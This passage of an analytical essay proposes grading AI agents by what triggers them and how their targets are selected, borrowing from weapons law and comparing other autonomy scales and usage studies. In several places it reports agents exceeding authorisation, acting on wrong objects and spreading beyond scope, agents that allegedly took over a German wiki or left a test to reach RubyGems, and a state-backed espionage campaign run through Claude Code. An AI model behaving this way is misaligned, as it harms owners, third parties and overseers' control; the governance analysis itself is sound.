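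A person names an object in this sense only if their choice ties the weapon to that object, so that it will not strike another that meets the same conditions. Having the object in mind is not enough. Suppose a saboteur wires a bomb to a general's desk drawer, meaning to kill only the general. The bomb will explode when anyone opens the drawer, and a secretary may open it first. Similarly, a mine laid in the path of one particular ship may strike another that arrives earlier.

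This test puts a vehicle mine and a Harpy in the same category, although the mine uses a spring and the Harpy uses a library of radar signals. A rule that treats them differently needs another basis, such as how narrow the target profile is, how far the weapon can travel or how long it can wait.

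## The case for sorting AI agents by trigger and selection

Weapons fall into two groups, depending on whether a person has named a specific target or only a class of targets. An autonomy scale needs more than two steps, and writers on human control of weapons have already worked out some of them.

### Grades of control over targeting

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, adapted research on how people supervise machines for the Geneva talks. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, describes five levels, starting with the most human control:

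1. A human deliberates about a target before starting an attack.
2. A program lists possible targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a human has to approve it.
4. A program selects a target and a human has a limited time to veto it.
5. A program selects a target and attacks it with no human involved.

Sharkey calls level 1 the ideal and would accept level 2 only if the operator has the time and attention to weigh each candidate. He rejects level 5 because the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself, and levels 3 and 4 because people tend to accept what a computer suggests. In an experiment he cites, operators supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight became significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendations were wrong and they only had to approve them. He thinks a short veto period makes this worse, and cites an American Patriot system that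 shot down two allied aircraft during the Iraq war, killing three aircrew.

The levels show that control over targeting comes in degrees. At levels 3, 4 and 5, however, the program selects the target, and only the human's ability to refuse it changes. To grade selection more finely, a scale must also measure how far people narrowed the choice before the program made it.

Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, come closer to this. They slightly modify Sharkey's levels and propose a "differentiated" scheme, in which the human control a weapon needs depends on its task, its surroundings and its abilities. By default, a human has to choose the target, as at levels 1 and 2, but states could agree on exceptions written as if-then rules. For example, if a weapon only defends against incoming shells and missiles and works in predictable surroundings,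 a supervisor with a veto is enough.

Amoroso and Tamburrini also discuss missiles that coordinate so that no two hit the same tank. Each missile picks its own tank, but a human has picked the line of tanks, so they place the attack at level 1. They consider the British Brimstone missile a borderline case when an operator only draws a box on the map and the missile searches it for targets, but they conclude that the missile, not the operator, makes the targeting decision. The Royal Air Force had to modify an early Brimstone that worked only this way because it did not meet the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. A machine makes the last choice in both examples, but in this mode Brimstone chooses from whatever it finds in the box rather than from a set of targets that people have fixed.

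### Ideas already carried over from weapons

The weapons debate has influenced writing on AI in general, mostly through "meaningful human control", the demand that people keep real influence over the use of force. According to *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025), Heyns argued in 2017 that meaningful human control should be a guiding principle for all AI. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) relates it to driving, medical diagnosis and the courts, and *The Controllability Trap* proposes a score for the quality of control over military AI agents. These works adopt a standard that control should meet, but not the tests that sort devices into kinds.

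The closest argument comes from the philosopher Jovana Davidovic. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, Davidovic (2026) argues that agents that combine battlefield data for commanders take over initiative and interpretation from people. An agent takes over initiative when, for example, it directs another sensor at a suspected target without going back to the operator. It takes over interpretation when, for example, it works out what a commander's plain-language order requires. Initiative resembles the question of what triggers an action, and interpretation the question of who selects its object. But Davidovic uses them to argue that some agents are unfit for lethal settings and does not turn them into grades.

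*A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025), a study of software that helps people explore data, classifies agents by what prompts them to act, but its scale runs in the opposite direction from the one the mine treaties suggest. An agent that acts only after an external stimulus, whether a user's instruction or a signal from other software, counts as having little autonomy. A land mine would have almost none by that standard. The scales differ because the study's test is whether the agent can start by itself, while the mine test is whether the person responsible chose the moment.

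Lassiter and Bent group existing autonomy scales for agents by whether they measure the agent's performance on tasks, the agent's role or the user's role. No published scale appears to rank agents by trigger and selection. The scale below does, taking the trigger from the mine treaties and selection from the 2026 Geneva text.

### Three triggers and four kinds of selection

The scale rates a deployment, meaning a model together with its instructions, tools and settings. The trigger is whatever starts a run of the agent, and it has three values:

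- **Person:** someone responsible for the agent starts it at a moment they choose.
- **Clock:** the agent starts at a time that someone set in advance.
- **Event:** something in the surroundings starts the agent, such as a message, a new file or an alarm.

A stranger's email counts as an event, even though a person wrote it, because the stranger is not responsible for the agent and may not know it exists. A footstep on a mine counts as an event for the same reason.

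Selection concerns the object of action, and it has four values:

- **Named object:** a human picks out the particular file, account, person or system.
- **Closed list:** a human fixes the candidates before the run, and the agent cannot add any.
- **Class:** a human describes a kind of object, and the agent finds the members.
- **Purpose:** a human states only an aim, and the agent decides what to act on.

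To tell a closed list from a class, one can ask whether someone could print out every candidate before the run begins. That is possible for "these forty customers" but not for "customers who complain this month". To tell a class from a purpose, one can ask a second person to use the description to sort some objects into those that fit and those that don't. They could do this with "invoices more than thirty days overdue" but not with "whatever is hurting our cash flow".

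Most of these values have counterparts among weapons. The missile aimed at a chosen ship has a named object, the six tanks a scout counted are a closed list, and a library of radar signals describes a class. The nearest example of a purpose comes from Davidovic, who imagines a commander telling an agent to maintain air superiority over a sector and the agent setting its own sub-goals.

Some deployments have more than one trigger. Anthropic lets users of Claude Code save a task that runs every night, when another program calls it, and whenever someone proposes a change to the code. Users can also start the same task by hand with a button. The simplest rule is to rate such a task by the trigger that gives its owner the least control over timing, much as the 1997 convention bans a mine that a person's presence can set off even if it also has an operator's switch.

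### Four everyday agents

All twelve combinations can occur in ordinary work. The table gives an instruction for each and places four sample agents among them.

| | Person | Clock | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named object | Coding agent: "Fix this bug" | "Renew this certificate on 1 March" | "If this server stops, restart it" |
| Closed list | "Close these five tickets" | "Back up these three databases nightly" | "When stock runs low, order from one of these two suppliers" |
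| Class | "Chase the unpaid invoices" | Clean-up agent: "Each night, delete build files over a month old" | Mail responder: "Answer customers who ask about an order" |
| Purpose | Research agent: "Help me understand this subject" | "Every Monday, improve the website" | "When sales fall, do something about it" |

The shop's mail responder starts whenever a message arrives, so its trigger is an event. Nobody at the shop knows who will write or when. The shop has described the kind of message to answer, and the agent decides whether each message fits, so its selection is by class.

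Suppose a developer starts a coding agent and tells it to fix one fault in one function. If the agent may change only that function, the trigger is a person and the object is named, so the agent belongs in the top row of the table. If it may also edit any other file that the repair seems to need, the developer has described those files only as a class, and the agent belongs two rows lower. Many coding agents have this broader permission, so fewer of them belong in the top row than their users might think.

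The clean-up agent starts at two in the morning because someone set the schedule, and its rule about old build files describes a class of files. If the instruction were only to keep the project tidy, the agent would have to decide what counts as mess, and it would move to the bottom row. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) shows the risk with a tidy-up prompt that led to four kinds of unauthorised action. The benchmark treats this as a problem of authorisation because an agent can finish the stated task and still do damage by taking steps its user never approved.

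In a realistic example from Feng and colleagues, a user asks the research agent for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The user starts the run but names no source, company or dataset, so selection is at the purpose level. This matters little while the agent only reads, but it matters more if the agent can also email economists, buy data or publish what it finds.

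### Evidence that naming the object matters

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) presents a benchmark that comes close to testing the selection values. It contains 69 routine software-operations tasks, such as deleting an old branch of code or restarting a service. Each task has 32 wordings, all with the same correct action. The wordings vary how clearly the user states the action, how precisely the user identifies the object, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to shared systems. Five combinations of model and agent software carried out the tasks without asking for approval at each step.

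How clearly the user identified the object had by far the largest effect. In runs where the agent acted, it did the right thing and nothing more 67.9% of the time when the user named the object uniquely, but only 8.6% of the time with the vaguest references, such as "the old one". With those references, it acted on a wrong object 75.1% of the time. Vagueness about the action had a smaller effect, lowering the success rate from 50.9% to 29.4%. The agents acted only somewhat less often when the object was unclear, in 59.5% of runs compared with 70.9% when the user had named it.

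Better models than those tested, which included Claude Haiku 4.5, are now available, and they may guess less often or ask more. The results also support one part of the scale more than the rest. They show that naming an object is much safer than identifying it badly, as when a user has a single object in mind but writes only "the old one". They do not show that deliberately describing a clear class, such as "all build files over a month old", is more dangerous than giving a closed list. Every run began with a user's instruction, so the benchmark provides no evidence about triggers.

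It does show that the selection test leaves out how a named setting can affect everything connected to it. Agents exceeded the permitted scope in 14% to 38% of runs, depending on the type of task, when the task involved a self-contained object such as a file or a ticket, and in 60% to 77% of runs when it involved a setting that controls live services, such as traffic routing.

### Pairs that have no ranking

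The main formal objection to the scale is that an agent's trigger and selection can vary independently, so each agent has two ranks instead of one. One agent is clearly more autonomous than another only if it ranks higher on one test and at least as high on the other.

Triggers can be ranked from person to clock to event, because the owner has less control over the timing at each step. On that ranking, the clean-up agent is above the coding agent on both tests. But the mail responder ranks higher on trigger and the research agent ranks higher on selection, so the two tests together don't place either above the other. A stranger can set off the mail responder at three in the morning, or a thousand times in an hour, but it can only answer people who have written in about an order. The research agent runs only when an analyst asks it to, but it goes wherever it judges that the question leads.

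Twelve cells make 66 pairs, and 18 of them have no ranking because one cell has the higher trigger and the other has the higher selection value. There are three ways to choose two different triggers and six ways to choose two different selection values, and each combination produces exactly one such pair, which gives 3 × 6 = 18. Mathematicians call an ordering that can leave some pairs unranked a partial order.

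Even this count assumes an order of triggers that a critic could reject. A nightly job can run for years after everyone has forgotten it, while an alarm may start an agent only when there is a real problem. If clock and event triggers are not ranked against each other, 28 pairs lack a ranking, and the number rises to 48 if none of the three triggers are ranked.

A regulator who wants to attach stricter duties to higher levels can't leave this open, because the makers of the mail responder and the research agent could each argue that the other's product deserved the stricter rule.

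### A level from selection and a duty from the trigger

The best reply is to rank agents by selection alone. Selection by named object is level 1, by closed list level 2, by class level 3, and by purpose level 4. This puts the coding agent at level 1, the clean-up agent and the mail responder at level 3, and the research agent at level 4. The trigger determines a separate duty, which applies at every level.

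The weapons talks offer a partial model for this. The ICRC proposed a ban that would have added a trigger test to paragraph 25's selection test without combining the two into one number, but states did not adopt it.

If a person starts each run of an agent, there could be no extra duty. If a schedule starts it, a named owner would have to confirm at intervals that the job is still wanted. If an event starts it, the owner would also have to limit what can start the agent, record each start and have a way to stop it. The triggering event must never count as permission for what the agent does next.

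Some products already follow part of this. When one of Anthropic's saved tasks starts, the stored instruction cannot count as approval or consent for actions during the run. Text that another program sends with the trigger is labeled as untrusted data. But *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), which examined 30 widely used agents, found no documented way to stop an agent on IBM watsonx or n8n. These are two of the six business platforms it found whose agents can start on events such as a new email or a database change, with no human involved in the run.

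With separate duties for each type of trigger, a regulator can also require different things of a nightly job and an alarm-driven one without deciding which is more autonomous. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* treats a recurring timer as one kind of event trigger. Still, one reason to separate them is that an outsider can set off an event trigger but cannot make a timer fire early. The 1996 mine protocol distinguishes them for the same reason.

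The reply has drawbacks. Ranking by selection settles the 18 difficult pairs by assuming that selection matters more, without proving it. It puts the research agent above the mail responder even if an analyst watches every step of the research and nobody at the shop ever reads the replies. It also ties 12 pairs that the trigger would separate, including the clean-up agent and the mail responder. A regulator could use the trigger to break the ties and put all twelve cells in a single order, but this would bring back the argument over clocks and events.

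Leaving the trigger out of the level also departs from how some researchers already rate agents. Staufer and colleagues, using the five levels of Feng and colleagues, place HubSpot's Breeze agents at levels 1 to 3 while someone is designing them and at level 5 once automatic triggers start them. Under the reply, adding such a trigger would change the owner's duties but not the agent's level. A certificate would therefore need to show both the level and the trigger, such as "level 3, event".

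Another weakness is that a closed list can be very long. An agent with a list of 50,000 customers would be at level 2, below an agent that looks for members of a class that has only three. The levels therefore need a separate limit on the number of objects.

### Who made which choice

The strongest practical argument for the scale is that an inspector can apply it before an agent runs, without measuring how intelligent the model is or guessing how it reasons. The triggers are in the agent's settings, and the selection value depends on the written instruction and on what the agent has permission to change. After a run, logs can confirm what happened. Microsoft, for example, keeps a step-by-step record of each agent's triggers and reactions. Its event triggers work only with the login of the person who built the agent, which helps show who set it up.

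The same two questions help to trace responsibility. Suppose the clean-up agent deletes files a colleague still needed. If they were build files over a month old, the agent followed the instruction, and the person who wrote it described the class badly. If they were last week's files, the agent or its maker is at fault. If the project ended in spring and the job kept running until autumn, whoever should have switched off the schedule is at fault. When the instruction gives only a purpose, such as "keep the project tidy", the first two cases are hard to tell apart because nobody specified which files to delete.

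People may even prefer to give machines vague goals. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid participants according to the die rolls they reported, so they could earn more by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they delegated the reports to a machine and had to specify what to report for each roll, about 75% asked for honesty. When they could only set a goal, on a dial between accuracy and profit, they could profit from cheating without spelling it out, and about 15% chose full accuracy.

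The parallel with selection is loose, because the dial changed how precisely people described the machine's behaviour, not which objects it acted on. The effect may also be weaker for agents that take written instructions. When participants wrote to a language model in their own words, about a quarter said they had asked for dishonesty, roughly the same share as among those who had to give explicit rules. Still, the experiment is a reason to put purposes at the top of the scale, because a person who states only an aim can more easily deny having chosen the result.

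*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) collects 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions. These breaches should not raise an agent's level, because the level records what a person left open. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* applies a similar principle. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent searches a shared computer cluster and picks the job with the most similar name, an automatic check blocks the cancellation, because the user did not choose that job and it may belong to someone else.

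## The case for other autonomy scales

The trigger-and-selection scale rates an agent by what its owner decided before a run. Other researchers look at what the user does during the run, rate several properties separately, or measure how agents perform and how people use them.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement. Their five levels describe the user's role, starting with the least autonomous agents:

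1. Operator: the user plans and directs the work. The agent helps on request and may suggest actions, but it does not carry out a suggestion until the user approves it.
2. Collaborator: the user and the agent both plan and do parts of the job. The user can edit the agent's plan and take over its work at any time.
3. Consultant: the agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for advice and preferences. The user can pause it or request changes but may have no way to take over.
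4. Approver: the agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs something such as a password, or wants permission for a consequential action.
5. Observer: the agent makes every decision. The user can read its activity log and has an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues describe how an agent at each of the five levels would handle the research request about generative AI. Before writing the report, a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from it. A level 4 agent proposes a bullet-pointed document and asks for a yes or no, while a level 5 agent writes the report without asking.

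The model, tools and computer stay the same throughout the example, which illustrates the essay's main claim that autonomy is a design decision developers can make separately from capability. A very capable agent has a low level of autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent that can only use a calculator has a high level if it runs all day in the background without supervision. Feng and colleagues say the calculator agent has a lot of autonomy but little "agency", by which they mean the capacity to act intentionally.

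Claude Code partly supports the claim. By default, the user must approve each action, and can turn this requirement off without changing the model. But then the user raises the level of autonomy, not the developer. The model also affects the level by pausing for clarification when it is uncertain. Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy an agent exercises.

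The scale also rates an agent by the role its design gives the user, even if the user doesn't perform that role. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers may stop paying attention and approve everything, the problem that led Sharkey to reject weapons whose operators only approve a computer's choice of target. Someone who clicks "yes" without reading has no more influence than an observer, but the agent stays at level 4.

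### Certificates and assisted evaluations

To get an autonomy certificate, a developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate.

A certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and operating environment. A developer who added a tool that could change a database would need to renew the certificate, because the agent might have new reasons to seek approval. Feng and colleagues also expect certificates to help developers combine agents. A team of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions that never came, and a team of only level 5 agents might be hard to steer or audit.

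The certifier also needs a way to measure the level. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a person or another AI agent stands by to help:

1. The tester sets a pass mark, and the agent attempts the tasks with no help. If it passes, it is at level 5.
2. If it fails, the stand-by user begins to approve and reject actions, as at level 4.
3. If it still fails, the user gives advice as at level 3, and becomes more involved each round until the agent passes.
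4. The tester uses logs of the user's involvement in the successful round to assign the level.

This takes five rounds for a level 1 agent, so a tester may start at the level that seems most likely and work up or down.

Because the test uses a pass mark, its result again depends on the agent's capability. An agent can fail the first round because it stopped to ask permission or because it worked alone and did the job badly. Suppose an agent deletes files without ever asking and picks the right ones 40% of the time. If the pass mark is 80% and the agent exceeds it only when a user vetoes its mistakes, the test points to level 4. In ordinary use, however, nothing would make the agent wait for a veto. The certificate is meant to set a maximum level, so a certifier should first check whether the agent ever asks.

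### Several scales instead of one

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended in 2012 that the US military stop using levels of autonomy. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, found that these levels drew too much attention to the computer and too little to how it works with its operator. The board wanted designers to set out which decisions belong to people and which to machines, and to recognise that the division can change between phases of a mission.

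The user-role scale avoids the first criticism because it describes the relationship between agent and user. The second criticism applies to it more strongly, because it assigns one number to a whole job, even though the user may plan carefully at the start and then stop watching.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, divide the subject by property instead of by phase. They rate each agent from 0 to 5 on four dimensions:

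- Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Its levels, adapted from those for self-driving cars, run from a system that can only do what its user dictates to one that performs all tasks without oversight.
- Efficacy is the power to affect the surroundings. It combines how much the agent can change with whether its environment is simulated, reachable only through people, or physical.
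- Goal complexity runs from no goal, through a single direct goal, to an agent that can set its own goals and interpret vague ones.
- Generality runs from no ability at any task, through skill at one task, to the full range of human cognitive work.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
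| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy score, although AlphaGo can affect only a game and Claude can operate a computer. A rule based on autonomy alone would treat them alike. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would match the strength of oversight to autonomy and use efficacy to help set safety requirements. A regulator would need more than one number to write a rule reflecting their view of full autonomy, which they consider undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its abilities are limited and it is reliably aligned with human aims.

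With four dimensions, many pairs of agents have no overall ranking, including three of the six pairs in the table. For example, the Waymo car scores higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality. The trigger-and-selection scale has the same problem, but to a lesser degree because it has only two dimensions.

The efficacy dimension also fits software agents poorly. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the world only through people, and in a physical one it handles tangible objects. An agent that deletes a company's records does real damage without doing either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe Claude as working mainly in a mediated environment, with some more direct influence through its tools. They present the efficacy scores as rough initial guidance. Agents that act directly on other software would need a clearer category.

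### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy used two samples. One came from interactive Claude Code sessions, where the company could follow a job from start to finish. The other consisted of 998,481 randomly chosen individual tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models.

Anthropic found that Claude Code users with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (stretches of work between starting and stopping), while more experienced users did so in about 9%. The experienced users were also more likely to let the agent act without approval. These habits point in opposite directions on the user-role scale, because giving up approvals moves a user towards observer, while interrupting to redirect the work is what a collaborator does.

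Anthropic sees this as a sign that users are actively monitoring the agent, no longer checking every step but intervening when something goes wrong. It also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more correction anyway. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

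Among the customers' tool calls, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% of those on complex tasks. Overall, 73% appeared to involve a person, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls, and manual checks found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true rates of involvement are probably lower.

Anthropic accepts that the length of a turn is an imperfect measure of autonomy. The company sells a mode that makes one model produce output 2.5 times faster. In that mode, a 45-minute turn spent entirely on producing output would take 18 minutes, even though the agent would do the same work with the same supervision.

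A June follow-up, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), measured who made the decisions in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counted as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions. This supports the Defense Science Board's view that a single level hides how people and machines divide the work.

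The result also matters for the selection test, because the study counts choosing which files to change as an execution decision. The result suggests that users often state the task and let the agent find the files. But the 20% figure also covers choices of code, programming language and commands, so it does not show how often users named the files themselves.

The follow-up also shows that long stretches of independent work do not require vague instructions. Each prompt from a novice typically led to about five actions by Claude, while each prompt from an expert led to about 12. The classifier recognised experts partly by how precisely they framed their directions. A scale based on the amount of work per prompt would therefore tend to rate agents as more autonomous when they had expert users.

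The follow-up leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic says is a substantial share of activity. The February figures on turns and interruptions also come only from interactive sessions. Neither set of figures measures how closely anyone supervises a nightly clean-up job or an agent that answers incoming mail.

### What METR measured

How much a model can do alone is a separate question from how much people let it do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures what models can do alone on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time.

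To find the horizon, METR runs the model on many tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If *h* is the horizon and *t* is the time a task takes a human, the predicted chance of success depends on log *h* − log *t*. The chance is 50% when *t* equals *h* and falls as tasks get longer.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) used 228 tasks and estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. Only 31 of the tasks would take a human eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Since 2023, the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every 131 days.

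*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next results in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

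The models did worse on work that needs judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of these evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Selection by purpose requires this kind of judgement, because the user has not specified what the agent should act on. A long time horizon on tasks with checkable answers is therefore weak evidence that an agent can handle an open-ended aim.

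A time horizon is better suited to tracking progress than to setting a regulatory threshold, such as stricter rules for models above eight hours. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model with a measured horizon of eight hours could then have a true horizon from about three and a half to more than 18 hours.

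Equal ratios on the scale also do not represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the AIs. Moving from a horizon of three minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

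Even a perfect time horizon would not measure how closely anyone supervises an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use this kind of task length as a possible measure of goal complexity, not autonomy. Anthropic notes that Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours in METR's earlier tests, while only one in 1,000 Claude Code turns lasted longer than 42 minutes. It warns that the figures are not directly comparable, but still takes them to suggest that people give models less freedom than the models could handle. This comparison is weak evidence, because a model might do five hours of human work in 42 minutes. Better evidence is that the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping when new models came out, which suggests that existing models could already do more than users asked of them.

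### How the AI Agent Index graded real products

Staufer and colleagues applied the five user roles to the 30 agents in their index, which describes products at the end of 2025. They relied on public documents, websites and demonstrations, and did not test the agents' behavior. An agent had to reach at least level 2 to be included. Each developer had four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 entries received substantive comments.

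Most agents received a range instead of a single level. Chat assistants such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT were mostly at levels 1 to 3, because they do one set of actions and then wait for the next message. One product can be at level 1 for ordinary chat and between levels 3 and 5 for its "deep research" function. ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf, spans levels 2 to 4. Staufer and colleagues warn that users of such products may not realise when a request will lead to real actions.

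Browser agents ranked higher, at levels 4 and 5. Once someone gives Perplexity's Comet or Browser Use's agent a task, they cannot easily steer it until it finishes.

Eight of the 13 business platforms offer AI help at levels 1 and 2 to people who are building an agent, while the finished agents often run at levels 3 to 5. The lower grade describes a person designing an agent with AI help and the higher one describes the deployed agent at work, so the gap does not mean that the agents turned out to be more autonomous than their makers had planned.

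When a customer creates an agent on HubSpot's platform, the agent's actions require approval by default. But agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval, and HubSpot cannot foresee every way customers will use them.

Staufer and colleagues place agents started by events at levels 3 to 5, but also report that no human takes part while these agents carry out the task. This is hard to reconcile with the scale, because a level 3 agent consults its user. The description fits only level 5, or a level 4 agent on a run where it never needs approval. The five roles work best when a user requests a task and stays while the agent does it.

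### The four sample agents on both scales

An agent's level on the user-role scale depends on how people supervise it, so the table assumes ordinary supervision for each of the four sample agents. The last column gives each agent's level on the trigger-and-selection scale, followed by the trigger.

| Agent | Assumed supervision | User's role | Selection level and trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent | An analyst comments on the plan and the findings | Consultant (3) | 4, person |
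| Coding agent | A developer approves the fix before it goes live | Approver (4) | 1, person |
| Clean-up agent | The owner can read a log and switch it off | Observer (5) | 3, clock |
| Mail responder | The shop can read sent replies and switch it off | Observer (5) | 3, event |

The research agent is at the top of the selection ranking and the bottom of the user-role ranking. It has the most freedom to choose what to act on, but the analyst sees its choices and can correct them. If the analyst left it to finish the report alone, it would rise to level 5 on the user-role scale and stay at level 4 on the selection scale.

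The two scales are not fully independent, though, because a user who becomes involved enough starts to select what the agent acts on. At level 1 of Feng and colleagues' example, the user finds the reports and asks the agent to summarise particular ones. The user therefore names the object of each action, even though the original request was open-ended.

The coding agent has the lowest selection level because it may change only one function. It ranks higher on the user-role scale because the developer leaves it alone until the fix is ready. Which rating is more useful depends on the error one is trying to prevent. The narrow permission stops the agent from rewriting the rest of the program, and the developer's approval may catch a bad repair inside the function.

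The clean-up agent ranks above the coding agent on both scales, but for different reasons. It ranks higher on the selection scale because it is free to find files that fit a description, and higher on the user-role scale because it has no one to consult at two in the morning. If it were told only to keep the project tidy, it would have more discretion and its selection level would rise, but its user-role level would stay at 5.

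The mail responder also ties with the clean-up agent on the user-role scale, and it is unclear who its user is. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which could be the customer who wrote the email. If shop staff had to approve each reply, the agent would be at level 4 from the shop's side, but the customer would still have no control over it, not even an off-switch.

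### People other than the user

The user's role does not show who bears the consequences. An agent that sorts its owner's holiday photographs and one that sends debt demands to strangers can both be at level 5. The owner of the photographs accepted the risk of mistakes, but the strangers did not, and they may not know that an agent wrote to them. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with AI.

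A defender of the scale can reply that it was never meant to measure harm. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy and agency as separate things to govern, and an agent's tools determine much of what it can do to other people. A certificate would apply only to specified tools and a specified environment, so giving the photo agent access to email would require a new assessment. They also acknowledge that a higher level does not always mean a higher risk. If a level 4 agent needs only a simple approval to do what a level 5 agent does alone, the risks are similar.

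The reply is a sound defence of the definition, but a regulator who based duties only on the five levels would still treat the photo agent and the debt agent alike. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy score would help, because their categories of environment partly reflect consequences for others. But the score measures how large an agent's effects are, not whether the people affected agreed to them.

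The selection test does slightly better because it requires the owner to say what the agent may act on. The description "customers who owe money" identifies the people who will receive the letters, but not everyone the agent could affect, such as a relative who shares the customer's bank account. A certificate, whichever scale it used, could list the outsiders whom an agent can contact, charge or keep records about. An agent's level would not change when that list grew, so any duties towards those people would have to depend on the list.

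## Agents that choose their own objects or are triggered by outsiders

A weapon has one kind of harmful act, the strike, and someone sets its target profile beforehand. What a mine selects can therefore only mean what it blows up. An agent may take hundreds of actions in one run, most of them harmless, and may give itself tasks that nobody mentioned. "Target" and "trigger" can define autonomy levels for agents only if it is clear which of those actions they refer to.

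### Nearly every agent selects something

The sample coding agent is at level 1 on the trigger-and-selection scale because its developer named the one function it may change. To find out why that function fails, the agent reads other files, decides which tests to run and looks up the documentation for a software library, none of which the developer named. If reading a file counts as acting on an object, the agent chose most of its own objects and belongs near the top of the scale. Almost any other agent would belong there too, because agents work out their next step from what they have just found.

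An obvious fix is to count only consequential acts, such as deleting a file, sending a message or spending money. The coding agent then returns to level 1. Weapons law similarly classifies a Harpy by who chose the radar it dives at, even though it compares many radar signals with its library. Counting only irreversible acts, which were rare in Anthropic's February study, would be too narrow, because an agent that shuts down a hospital's booking system for a day does serious harm even if an engineer can switch it back on.

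Someone also has to decide which acts count. The owner knows what matters to the business but may not foresee what the agent will try. The developer knows the tools better but has an interest in keeping the list short. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* notes that, without clearer standards, companies have wide discretion over which agent behaviour the public hears about. OpenAI did report an incident in May 2026 in which thousands of its agents allegedly took control of a German website, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident* (2026). It did not report another incident that month, in which its models left a test and interacted with RubyGems, a registry of software packages, although Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the EU's AI Act required it to. The agent could judge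 each act as it arises, but its judgement would be unreliable if it had a false belief about its surroundings.

A regulator could set a minimum list of consequential acts. A rule that is easier to check, and new to this comparison, would count an act as consequential if it changes something outside the agent's own workspace or gains access to something its owner has not made public. People can often tell from logs whose system an agent reached, but they may never agree on how serious an act was. The rule has to depend on the act's effects rather than the agent's permissions, because the agents on the German wiki used nominally read-only access to coordinate.

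Even this rule can miss a series of acts that do harm only in combination. A regulator would have to rate the series as a whole, which requires knowing what the acts are for.

### People chose the victims and the AI did most of the work

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation by a group it describes as Chinese and state-sponsored. The group used Claude Code to break into the networks of companies and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, and investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

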